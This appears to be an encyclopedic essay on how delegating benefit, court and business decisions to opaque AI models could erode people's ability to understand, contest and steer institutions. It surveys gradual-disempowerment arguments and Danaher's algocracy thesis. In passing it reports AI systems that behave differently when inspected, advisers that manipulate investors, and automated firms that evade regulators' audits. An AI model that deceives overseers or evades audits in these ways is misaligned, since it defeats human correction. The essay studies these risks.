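# Delegation to opaque AI systems and the erosion of human understanding of institutions

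## What it means to hand decisions to a system nobody can inspect

Delegation to opaque AI systems means letting artificial intelligence (AI) models settle consequential decisions when the people who need to understand the reasons for an output cannot do so. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) describes how governments are exploring AI for tax processing, benefit claims and risk assessments in law enforcement. Banks and employers also use it to choose borrowers and staff. Researchers in AI safety, law and public administration have begun to ask how this affects institutions, the lasting organisations and sets of rules through which people make collective decisions, such as welfare agencies, courts and markets. They worry not only about individual mistakes but also that people could become less able to understand and control the institutions themselves,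 even if no model is hostile.

### One benefit claim, decided twice

In a hypothetical case, a woman loses her job at a cannery and applies for unemployment benefit. A caseworker assesses the claim against written rules, one of which requires 26 weeks of paid work in the past year. Her file shows 24, so the caseworker refuses the claim in a letter that cites the rule and the count. The claimant can see that the count leaves out three weeks with a second employer, and she has the payslips. The caseworker can justify the refusal to a colleague by pointing to the rule and the count. A judge can check the count and whether the agency had the power to make the rule. A minister who hears that seasonal workers keep failing the test can lower the requirement to 20 weeks and estimate from the files how many more people will qualify.

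Suppose the agency switches to a model trained on several hundred thousand past claims. The model estimates the chance that each claimant is entitled, as a number between 0 and 1, and the agency pays when the number is above 0.60. The same woman scores 0.54. She learns that she fell short and perhaps receives a list of contributing factors. The caseworker sees the score but cannot work out why it is 0.54 and not 0.64. The judge can order the agency to hand over the training records, the error rates and the model itself, and an expert can run altered copies of the claim through it. But they may never find the step at which the model applied the 26-week rule, because there may be no such step. The minister can move the threshold, order a retraining or scrap the system, but will find it harder to stop the model from shutting out seasonal workers, because there is no written rule to amend.

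The example makes written rules look slightly better than they are. Agencies put their rules into software long ago, and *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites the eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California. Those systems typically failed because the software contained wrongly coded rules or distorted the policy behind them. Thousands of intersecting rules can also be too much for a person to keep in mind, and even a readable rule can have unintended effects. A bar on applicants with more than six months' unemployment, for example, may exclude women on maternity leave. Still, when such a system goes wrong, somebody can find the faulty line. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) argues that although bureaucratic decisions are complex, people can understand them and so have a chance of getting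 unfair ones corrected.

### Why a trained model has no rule to point to

A neural network, the kind of model in the second office, is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each entry in the claimant's file becomes a number. A unit in the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function (often one that turns negative totals into zero) and passes the outcome to the next layer of units. The last layer produces the score. The weights start as random numbers. During training, a program compares the score for a past claim with the known result, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this across the archive many times. People choose the data and write the training procedure, but no one sets the weights by hand.

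An auditor could print out every weight in the model and still have no reasons for a refusal. No single weight represents "worked 26 weeks". The number of weeks worked affects the score through many weights, which also process information about age, address or earlier claims, and an extra week of work may raise one claimant's score and barely change another's. The printout is a complete causal account of the refusal, but *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) points out that someone who asks why an application was refused wants a justification as well as a cause. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) says public authorities must similarly connect an outcome to the relevant facts and rules in a way the affected person can follow.

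Some trained models do meet that standard, or come close. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a logistic regression, a formula that gives each factor its own weight, to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Rystrøm and colleagues class it as a "glass-box" system because auditors can see directly which factors raise a score. With a "black-box" system, auditors have to rely on testing its behaviour from outside and on approximate explanations built afterwards. Interpretability research tries to explain such a model's outputs from its internal computations, and has so far had partial success.

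Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, add another difficulty because their explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not report what produced the output. An agency could ask one to assess the claim and draft the refusal, and the letter would read much like the caseworker's, with a rule and a reason in it. Even if the letter were fluent and right about the law, nothing would guarantee that the stated reason was the actual basis of the output, as Rystrøm and colleagues warn.

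### Which kinds of opacity disclosure can cure

In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the lack of technical training among the people affected, and the complexity of the learned model. All three could easily apply to the benefit office. The supplier's contract forbids publication, neither the claimant nor the judge has studied statistics, and the network contains no readable rule.

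If a system is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret, disclosure solves the problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner protects the method as a trade secret, but a reviewer with statistical training could assess it if it were disclosed. Publication alone does little for a claimant without that training, though she can get help from an expert witness or an auditor. Neither disclosure nor expert help removes the opacity that comes from a model's complexity. Publishing a complex model would still be worthwhile because experts could test it far more thoroughly, but they would be examining numbers that do not correspond to reasons.

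A system is therefore opaque to particular people. Müller calls opacity "shallow" when the affected person cannot see the reasons but the institution could find them if it wanted to, and uses the standard term "black box" opacity when the analysts cannot see them either. An agency that answers "the computer decided" may be in either position, and a court can solve the problem by ordering it to look only if the opacity is shallow. Rost adds a form that Burrell did not list, in which a model behaves differently under inspection, and cites tests where advanced models recognised safety evaluations with about 80% accuracy. Even full access to such a model would not show how it behaves in use. Rost offers this scheme as a set of hypotheses, based on one analyst's reading of six governance arrangements.

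### How much a person still decides

Opacity would do limited harm if officials treated a score as one opinion among several. Delegation begins when they stop. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines delegation as adopting an AI output in a consequential decision with limited checking, limited comparison with alternatives or reduced deliberation. Under this definition, asking a model for background information is not delegation.

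The agency could arrange its benefit decisions in four ways:

- **Advice.** The caseworker reads the file, forms a view and consults the score.
- **Human in the loop.** The model produces a decision, which takes effect only when the caseworker approves it.
- **Human able to intervene.** Decisions go out automatically, and a supervisor can stop or reverse them.
- **No human.** Nobody looks at the case unless the claimant complains.

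An AI system that only advises caseworkers on paper is in effect making the decisions if they always take its advice. A caseworker with 200 approvals to get through in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, so approval can become a formality. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe how human supervision turns into a rubber stamp when the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default. The presence of a human reviewer then matters less than whether that person has the time, information and incentive to disagree.

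The arrangement on paper still has legal consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that change their legal position or affect them about as seriously. Where the law permits such decisions, people can demand human intervention and contest the result. An agency therefore has a reason to keep a caseworker in the loop regardless of how much the caseworker checks.

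### Understanding, contesting and steering

Understanding an institution means being able to say why it decided as it did. Contesting a decision means challenging it and having it corrected, and steering an institution means changing how it makes later decisions. Wuttke and colleagues draw almost the same distinctions when they ask whether people can assess delegated decisions, challenge them and reverse the delegation. A person can have some of these abilities without the others, as the benefit claim shows, though they often go together.

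People can lose their understanding of a system and still be able to challenge its decisions or stop using it. Nobody may be able to explain why a model gave a claimant a score of 0.54, but she can still obtain her file, find that three weeks are missing from it, and have the agency correct the record. If her new score is 0.63, the agency pays. The minister can also still withdraw the model.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out formally why this is possible. In their notation, x̃ stands for the facts in the agency's file and p̂(x̃) for the model's estimate that the woman is entitled. The agency pays if p̂(x̃) > τ, where τ is the threshold, here 0.60. The decision that her real circumstances warrant depends instead on whether p(x) > τ, where x is the correct set of facts and p the true probability given those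 facts. She can attack the gap between the two without ever opening the model:

- She can show that the file is wrong, so that x̃ differs from x.
- She can show that other models with equal support in the data put her above the threshold, which makes her refusal an accident of which model the agency happened to pick.
- She can produce evidence that the file has no place for and that overrules the score.

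The usual explanation tools are less helpful to someone contesting a decision. A counterfactual explanation tells her what change would have altered the result, such as two more weeks of work. If that seems absurd, she has grounds to suspect an error somewhere among cases like hers, but that doesn't establish an error in her own. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information sufficient to trigger a review from information sufficient to overturn a decision. A suspicious explanation may be enough for a review.

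All of this requires some cooperation from the agency. A claimant can correct a file only if she can see it, and she cannot train rival models herself. European law helps her. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the right of access includes an explanation of how a person's data led to the result, detailed enough for the person to check and contest it.

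A person may be unable to contest a decision even when they fully understand it. If parliament abolished appeals in the earlier example of written rules, the claimant would still know exactly why the caseworker refused her and could prove the count wrong. The minister could change the rule for next year, but her own refusal would stand.

Steering can also fail, even when the rules are readable and the tribunal works. Suppose the agency has let go the staff who knew how to assess claims, and a supplier controls the software under a long contract. The tribunal corrects refusals one by one, but the next season's cannery workers receive the same refusals. As human expertise shrinks, taking the work back becomes more expensive, even when the system performs poorly. Wuttke and colleagues call this "dependency".

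Rost observes that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works internally, and suggests that powers of correction may therefore hold up better than legitimacy as systems outgrow their overseers. That seems right but incomplete, because a minister who wants to help seasonal workers without affecting anyone else's claims can't do so by shutting the system down. Retraining it might work, but might also change the results for single parents, and the agency would have to know to check for that.

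### The thesis and what would test it

The thesis is that if institutions hand enough decisions to opaque models, people could become unable to understand, contest or steer those institutions, even if no model is hostile or seeks power. This would happen through a series of choices that each look sensible, as offices adopt a cheaper or more accurate system, check it less and lose the skills they used before. It is one part of the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes.

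Evidence for this claim would have to show that officials in working institutions adopt outputs unchecked and cannot reconstruct the reasons when asked, that wronged people fail to get corrections as a result, and that agencies cannot return to their earlier methods when they want to. There is little evidence on the first point. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that most studies of the public's use of chatbots for advice measure intentions or self-reported use, and few observe what people do with an output. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the complexity of legislation and the power of democratic mechanisms to alter outcomes. Both are rough measures. Laws, for example, can grow more complicated for reasons unrelated to AI.

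The thesis would be weaker if agencies could drop a model without much trouble, if appeals succeeded as often as before, or if the model's explanations proved faithful under testing. It would also be weaker if people turned out to be poor at explaining their own decisions. Müller remarks that this human ability is not too impressive, and notes the argument that critics hold machines to a double standard. If the reasons in caseworkers' letters were often made up after the decision, less is lost by using a model than the cannery example suggests.

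Evidence from benefits disputes is mixed on whether access to a system helps people challenge its decisions. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) catalogues government-benefit cases by how much access the challengers had. Challengers with full access succeeded in a 2016 case over Medicaid in Idaho, while an administrative challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system, with no access, failed in 2012. But in 2021 California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits even though the challengers had no access. Access probably helps, but the comparison is hard to interpret because courts may be more likely to order disclosure in strong cases.

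Wuttke and colleagues showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that gave only the benefits of AI raised trust in government by half a point compared with descriptions of human officials, but they also raised the feeling of lost control. On a seven-point scale, that feeling averaged 4.14 for human officials, about 4.5 for AI when only its benefits were described, and about 5.4 when the description also warned about opacity, dependency or the difficulty of challenging decisions. Surveys like this measure how people feel after reading a text, and people could feel quite in control of an agency they no longer controlled.

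How far all such evidence applies depends on the type of system studied. In a review of 91 influential papers on AI in government, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31% motivated their work with one kind of system but studied another, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. Researchers can learn a good deal about delegation from a scandal over badly coded benefit rules, but very little about neural networks.

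## The arguments that opaque delegation could cost people control

Writers support the thesis with two different arguments. AI safety researchers predict that if firms and governments keep handing decisions to AI, people will lose influence over those institutions and may never get it back. Political philosophers argue on moral grounds that public bodies have no right to rule people through a process those people cannot follow, however good the results. An agency could avoid one problem and still have the other. Suppose the cannery worker's agency uses a model that pays more of the right people than the caseworkers did, and a minister can withdraw it any day. Humans have hardly lost control, but the worker can still object that nobody can tell her why she scored 0.54.

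### Two stories of losing control without a takeover

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published *What failure looks like* in March 2019 as an alternative to the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a malicious machine surprises its makers and seizes power. The first part of the post distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are harder to measure. Reported crimes are easy to count, so trial and error works well for reducing them, by testing many policies and keeping the ones that lower the number. Preventing crime is harder to measure and requires understanding why a policy works. Because machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, Christiano expects institutions to improve faster at hitting their targets than at serving the purposes behind them.

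The same could happen at the benefit office. Suppose the agency judges its system by the number of successful appeals and keeps adjusting it to lower that number. More accurate decisions would lower it, but so would refusal letters that discourage people from appealing. An official who notices can add a second target, such as claimants' satisfaction, but further adjustment may then produce letters that please claimants without helping them. Christiano thinks people will manage such repairs for a while, until the repairs become too hard for human reasoning and people leave them to trial and error too. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people would be getting richer and could reasonably argue that the machines' purposes were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

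Andrew Critch, also an AI safety researcher, told a story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software firms sell tools that recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the tools can do nearly all their work, and companies that are slow to automate fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another because human-run banks and suppliers are too slow. They form a "production web" that sells people plentiful cheap goods. Regulators try to find out how the companies do it, but they learn little from audits, since the companies have stopped using currencies that leave a paper trail and their real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters". Lawyers struggle to prove harm when consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies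 are too well defended and too necessary to stop, and they gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate and keep the companies' business. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues whoever carries out each step, just as a group walking to a restaurant keeps walking if one member wanders off. On this view, fixing a single company or AI system would achieve little, and it might be easier to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

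The story is least convincing about the shareholders. They own the companies and presumably want to stay alive, so it is odd that every board lets the business drift so far from their interests. Critch's explanation is that nobody chose the real objectives, which training produced from whatever made businesses productive in the early years. The AI systems in the story are therefore misaligned in the sense that they don't pursue what their owners want, although they don't plot against anyone. The same is true in the first part of Christiano's post, where advisers manipulate investors into thinking their money is changing the world. Both stories describe a coherent sequence of events, but coherence alone is not a reason to expect those events to happen. Critch's story also ends in human extinction, and the thesis about institutions could be true without such a drastic outcome.

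### The argument from dependence

Kulveit and colleagues offer a more general argument, with a cause that the two stories leave mostly in the background: institutions serve people partly because they need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Companies therefore have to please people as customers and pay them as workers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a soldier can refuse an order. This is implicit alignment, and people find it hard to appreciate because they have never lived without it. In outline, the argument runs:

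1. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. As AI gets better and cheaper at mental work, organisations that hand decisions to it will outcompete those that keep people closely involved.
3. As human participation shrinks, people lose both their deliberate influence and the protection that their usefulness gave them.
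4. A loss of influence over the economy, culture or the state leads to losses in the other two, so people cannot rely on one to repair the rest.
5. Past some point, people have no realistic way to recover what they have lost.

The conclusion is that people could permanently lose meaningful influence even though no AI system is trying to take it from them.

Kulveit and colleagues support the claim that dependence protects people by pointing to rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar revenue. These governments need their citizens' taxes less and tend to be more independent of them. The pattern is suggestive but has exceptions. Norway has a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy, though it built that democracy before the oil arrived. Retired people also complicate the claim, since they do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them rather well because they vote. But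 votes may protect pensioners only while the state still depends on the rest of the population, and no country has yet tried doing without that dependence.

### How hard competition pushes

Firms have reasons to delegate to AI besides better decisions. A firm can copy a trained model for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people brings payroll taxes and labour law, which have few equivalents for AI. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it, which leaves fewer experts to go back to. For states, Kulveit and colleagues add military rivalry and the appeal of a bureaucracy that takes no bribes and never disobeys.

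How much this matters depends on how much human involvement holds an organization back. Suppose two insurers start at the same size, and one delegates everything and grows by 10% a year. If the other keeps people checking its decisions and grows by 8%, it will still have 41% of their combined business after 20 years. If the checking cuts its growth to 2%, it will have 18%. These invented figures show why "will outcompete" can mean anything from a modest disadvantage to a severe one. A benefits agency has no rival competing for its claimants. It delegates because of budgets and backlogs, and a parliament can relieve both if it wants to.

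People may also lose influence before any of them lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will at first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants rather than with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, even though their output departs from the values people would express unaided, important work will drift away from those values. A count of human staff would not reveal this drift, because a person would still sign the work.

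Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, doubt that any of it will happen quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing AI methods from building products with them and from adopting those products, and argues that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to reorganise them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems. Institutions would then have time to learn from failures and keep people in charge.

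*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. So far the assumption has held up well. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes how a general-purpose OpenAI model in May 2026 disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed eighty years earlier. But Narayanan and Kapoor's point is about adoption, and a model's ability does not by itself lead a ministry to use it.

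Slow adoption is a good answer to the fear that people will lose control before they notice, but a weaker answer to an argument that already assumes many small steps. Over thirty years, a whole generation of caseworkers could retire without successors. The pace matters less than whether people can notice and undo a loss at each step. Slow adoption gives institutions a chance to do this, but doesn't ensure that they will. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's job to be controlling AI systems, which gets harder if people cannot understand why the systems reach their decisions.

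### Who would lose, and for how long

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI would not take charge of the economy even if it did most of the work, leaving people with lower wages and less to spend. People own the capital, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give people the money. Davidson also can't see how the few dozen people who control the leading governments and AI companies would end up powerless unless the AI were misaligned. He thinks an extreme concentration of power among a few humans is more likely.

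Davidson may well be right, but it would make little difference to the cannery worker. Most people in a country could be unable to understand, contest or steer its institutions while 500 shareholders still could. Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer and lose only their share of influence. Davidson's correction matters more for deciding how to respond. If a few people still hold the power, everyone else has human opponents, and taxes, competition law and elections are at least the right kind of tool, provided people use them while these tools are still effective.

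A good example supports the claim that losses spread. If automation left most citizens without wages, the state could support them from taxes on AI profits. That would solve the income problem, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their money. In the terms of Kulveit and colleagues, the burden of keeping the economy aligned would shift to the state just when it had less reason to listen to citizens. They also describe how the tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to influence policy and public attitudes.

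Tobacco can equally serve as a counterexample, since governments eventually restricted smoking and attitudes changed with the law. Kulveit and colleagues call the links between economy, culture and state "agnostic" to human values, which means that improvements can spread through them as well as harms. Their argument for a downward spiral therefore also requires that incentives in all three favour replacing people. That is plausible for cost-cutting firms and for states in an arms race, but less obvious for culture, where people will still choose much of what they read and watch.

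The hardest part of these arguments to establish is that the loss of control would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1. A parliament could keep all its formal powers and still score close to zero. The paper points out that a low score describes conditions at one time. A country could score close to zero for ten years and then recover. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost, for good, every realistic means of restoring their influence.

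*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain of causes that would make recovery impossible. Institutions come to see human deliberation as a burden, so they delegate more. People then lose the capacity they no longer use, which makes it impossible for them to contest decisions and makes the loss permanent. "Impossible" is too strong, since the cannery worker needs only her file and her payslips to contest a refusal. The lost skill harms the agency instead, because it cannot take the work back. Park, writing about mathematicians, observes that a country cannot produce trained people on demand, since the training takes years and needs teachers who learned the same way. That would make recovery slow and expensive. It might become impossible if the teachers were gone too, or if reliance on AI eroded the shared knowledge they taught,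 as some formal models of "knowledge collapse" suggest it could.

### What opacity adds

Kulveit and colleagues discuss opacity mostly when they describe how people would lose the ability to correct what was happening. None of their five premises mentions it, and much of their argument would work without it.

Oversight is the clearest case. Courts and parliaments can question a human official, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest that an AI system's decision process might be too complex for meaningful human review, and that any review might depend on "yet more AI-driven cognition". They also suggest that AI labour in companies could be too fast, large and complex for people to supervise. A review that uses AI can still be useful. People rely on instruments they could not build, and an auditor might test a benefits model with a second model from a different supplier. But the auditor would need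 a reason to trust the second model, which may make the same mistakes as the first if both learned from the same past claims.

If AI systems draft and interpret legislation, the rules could become so complicated that citizens need AI to deal with them. In the extreme case, the rules would suit machines better than human readers. Trading might also become too fast for people to take part in, and the economy too complex for them to make informed decisions or regulate it.

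These problems differ, but all of them leave people unable to follow the reasons for what happens to them. Oversight fails because nobody can tell from the model why it made a decision. The law might consist entirely of published sentences, each clear on its own, and still be too long for people to follow. In a fast market, an analyst might be able to explain every trade, but a month too late. Interpretability research, if it succeeded, would directly help with oversight. It would do less for a citizen facing 40,000 pages of readable rules, who needs fewer rules or a trustworthy guide, or for a regulator who needs the market to slow down.

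Gradual disempowerment does not require opacity, because people could also lose their influence to AI that they understand perfectly. A state could use only glass-box formulas and publish every weight, while getting its revenue from automated firms and using machines to guard its buildings. Any citizen could find out why the state had done something, but a strike or a tax revolt would barely hurt it. In one version of Critch's story, regulators demand detailed reports on what the automated companies spend and why. Some countries then attract the companies with looser rules, and strict countries have to relax their own or fall behind.

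Opacity alone isn't enough to make people lose control. Doctors have long prescribed drugs that did well in trials before anyone could explain how they worked, and they can stop if patients come to harm. A single opaque model in an agency with working appeals and experienced caseworkers poses a similarly manageable risk.

Opacity makes each step of the argument more likely, mainly by making decisions more expensive to check. Suppose an office checks a decision only when the check costs less than it is expected to save, or c < qL, where c is the cost of the check, q the chance that the decision is wrong and L the loss from leaving it wrong. If 4% of refusals are wrong and each wrong one costs the office $500 in appeals and back payments, a check is expected to save $20. The office will check if a caseworker can compare the file with a written rule for $8, but not if the check takes an hour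 of a specialist's time at $90, even though the error rate is the same. Opacity also hides gradual drift and leaves a minister with only crude ways to correct it. And because checking is more expensive, firms that skip it gain a bigger advantage, which strengthens the competitive pressure.

### Would a well-aligned adviser warn people in time?

The prediction could come true even if every AI system obeys its owner and none wants power. Kulveit and colleagues write that drift can occur while each system follows the "local specification" of its goals. In the benefits example, the treasury's system finds savings, the agency's system clears the backlog, and the supplier's system wins contract renewals, all as their owners asked. Together, the systems could remove the caseworkers and make the supplier irreplaceable, which none of the three owners had chosen and perhaps none would have.

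Davidson thinks good alignment would prevent this loss of control. If the technical problem were solved, leaders could have truthful assistants, cleverer than any human, that would warn them if they were heading for catastrophe. He also argues that a gradual risk leaves time to respond, and that people would understand it much better once it had started. He also doesn't expect half-aligned AI to last. People would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, thinking over a hundred times faster than humans. These systems would either solve the problem or turn out to be misaligned enough to pose the familiar danger of AI that seeks power. Davidson accepts that all humans could lose power even if the technical problem were solved, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

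This objection is serious, and it may well hold for the handful of people at the top. But a warning works only if the adviser foresees the problem, reports it honestly and finds a listener who believes it. A leader who can't inspect an adviser's reasoning will have trouble telling an honest adviser from one that has learned to say what the leader wants to hear. Christiano's manipulated investors are in that position, with advisers who tell them that all is well. Davidson would reply that he has assumed truthful AI, but somebody still has to establish that it is truthful, and opacity makes that harder. In the same notes, the strongest case he can make for gradual disempowerment includes customers who prefer AI that plays down the danger and who dismiss the people using truthful systems.

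Even a believed warning may not be enough if no firm can afford to act on it alone. Davidson answers that only a few countries and companies matter and that they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation stable. A standard model of repeated rivalry bears him out, up to a point. Suppose each company earns R = 3 a year if all keep people in charge, T = 5 if it secretly delegates everything while the others hold back, and P = 1 if everyone delegates. Once the others discover a cheat, after k years, they all delegate for good. Let δ be the weight a company gives to next year's earnings relative to this year's. Cheating then fails to pay as long as

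δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 1/2.

If rivals discover secret delegation after one year, cooperation can hold as long as companies value next year at least half as much as this year. If discovery takes four years, they must value next year at least 84% as much as this year (δ ≥ 0.84). Cooperation therefore depends on companies being able to see how far their rivals have delegated, which is hard when a human still signs every decision. The model also assumes that rivals can catch up with a company that cheats. If four years of secret delegation give that company a permanent lead, its rivals can't punish it later.

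Davidson also raises the more basic question of why handing decisions to AI would be bad. He argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, that aligned AI might be better on every count, and that keeping it out could be a grave mistake. Predicting that people will lose influence does not answer his question, because he is asking what that influence is worth.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

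In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher asks whether public decisions remain legitimate when the people bound by them cannot understand how they were made. By "legitimate" he means that the authorities have the right to impose them. "Algocracy" is his name for governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. The term does not imply that computers have seized power, and he thinks such systems can have many virtues. He sets aside the complaint that they collect data in secret, which he treats as a separate concern about privacy.

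He takes his model from the philosopher David Estlund, who asked why the wise should not simply rule. The case for letting them goes as follows:

1. Political decisions can be better or worse by standards that do not depend on how people reached them.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which decisions meet those standards.
3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the authority.
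4. Decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite makes them.

Estlund calls this rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy", and he thinks it is a threat because the steps in the argument for it look reasonable but the conclusion does not. He argues that good results are not enough and that a government must also be able to justify its procedures to people in terms they can understand and could accept. An elite may be unable to do that because its reasoning is too difficult or because its members know more than they can put into words.

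Danaher replaces the elite with algorithms. If a system finds tax evaders better than any inspector, the reasoning that favoured the wise now favours the system, and its workings may be even harder to explain. His own argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
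3. Reliance on such systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an illustration. Staff used to shelve books with books and DVDs with DVDs. Under "chaotic storage", software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers collecting an order have to follow a route plotted by the software. Everyone understands that the system is meant to save space and time, but nobody could find a particular book unaided. Danaher worries that public decision-making could change in a similar way, from systems that are easy to follow to ones that are beyond human reason.

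Danaher argues that comprehension is required because legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. He rejects judging by results alone, because that could justify treating a witness cruelly to get more accurate evidence, and by procedure alone, because a respectful process can have terrible results. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) reaches a similar demand from the democratic ideal of public reason. It argues that those who use automated systems owe the people affected a justification, and that this ideal helps to settle what kind of principles the justification should appeal to. On either account, Davidson's benevolent AI would still fall short, because people would receive good government without having any part in it.

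Danaher is less precise about how much people must understand. He writes that they must be able to scrutinise the factors a system uses, though not in fine detail, and that knowing it picks out likely tax evaders is not enough. The Allegheny County formula would presumably meet this standard and a large neural network would not, but many systems fall between the two, such as a complex model whose operator can name the five factors that usually matter most.

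Danaher claims that algorithms tend to reduce human comprehension, though he accepts that designers could in principle make them easier to understand. He gives three reasons to doubt that they will, and disclosure laws would address only the first. First, trade secrets and official secrecy protect many systems. Second, machine learning produces rules that its own programmers cannot always explain. Third, each new algorithm is added to older ones written by different teams, so even an expert might need a very long time to work out what the whole system does.

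Danaher considers two responses. The first, resistance, means blocking or dismantling the systems, as the writer Evgeny Morozov has urged. Danaher doubts that this would work, because the technology is everywhere and people barely notice it. He also doubts that it would be right, because tax agencies are short of staff and every evader they miss costs public services money. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automation could protect minorities from the unconscious bias of human officials. Danaher does not endorse that argument, since programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks it suggests that fairness may sometimes count in favour of algorithms.

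Accommodation means keeping the systems and finding some way for people to go on taking part. Danaher tries four ways and is satisfied with none of them:

- **Human review.** Reviewers cannot review what they cannot interpret. If the system is interpretable, most citizens will still need experts to explain it to them, and the rule of algorithms turns into the rule of experts.
- **Enhancement.** Drugs or implants might sharpen people's minds, but not enough to follow a process with billions of components.
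- **Watching the authorities.** Citizens can record officials with their own cameras and sensors. This gives them data about decisions without an understanding of the reasons.
- **A personal AI.** Individuals lack the large datasets that governments and companies hold, somebody else has to build their assistant, and they may simply end up obeying it.

Danaher suspects that partnership with AI can be a stage on the way to deference, and he cites chess as an example. When he wrote, the best play came from teams of humans and computers, and strong human players were sometimes a handicap because they second-guessed the machine. Chess programs have since become so good that a human partner adds very little, which supports his suspicion. His other doubts about a personal AI now look weaker, because cheap chatbots can explain an official letter to almost anyone. Some people hope that chatbots will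 make government easier to follow, but they can explain only the reasons that the agency gives. Danaher's best hope is to combine laws that restrict agencies to reviewable systems with enhancement or partnership, so that ordinary people, and not just experts, can do the reviewing. He is rather pessimistic about the chances of this working.

### Human officials are opaque too

One objection is that nobody understands human institutions either. People already rely on experts to explain the decisions that affect them, and many of those explanations are guesswork. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues ask whether critics of AI apply a double standard. A judge can give reasons for a sentence but can't describe the state of her neurons. Those reasons may be incomplete or wrong, since people are often unaware of what influenced them. Zerilli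 and colleagues conclude that some demands for transparent AI exceed what any human could provide, and that the kind of explanations people give one another should be enough for machines too.

They are right that an agency need not account for every weight in a network. Danaher replies that reliance on experts is a compromise people should get rid of if they can. This does not really answer the objection, because it is a complaint about present arrangements and gives no reason to think AI would be worse.

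One better reply is that a human official's stated reasons have consequences even when they are not the true cause of the decision. Once a caseworker writes that 24 weeks are too few, the claimant has something to disprove, and colleagues and judges can hold her to refusing the next person with 24 weeks. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) describes public decisions as belonging to a community of practice, and argues that the opacity of machine learning keeps its outputs from fitting into one. The article grants that privatisation also detaches decisions from the public, so the problem did not begin with AI. Courts could close part of the gap by holding an agency to the reason in its letter, whether a person or a machine wrote it, and overturning the refusal if that reason proved false.

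A second reply is that caseworkers have different prejudices, so a claimant who has bad luck with one may do better with another. When one model handles every claim, everybody with the same unusual work history gets the same mistake. Models do have one advantage, which is that investigators can rerun them on altered files, and they cannot do that with a caseworker.

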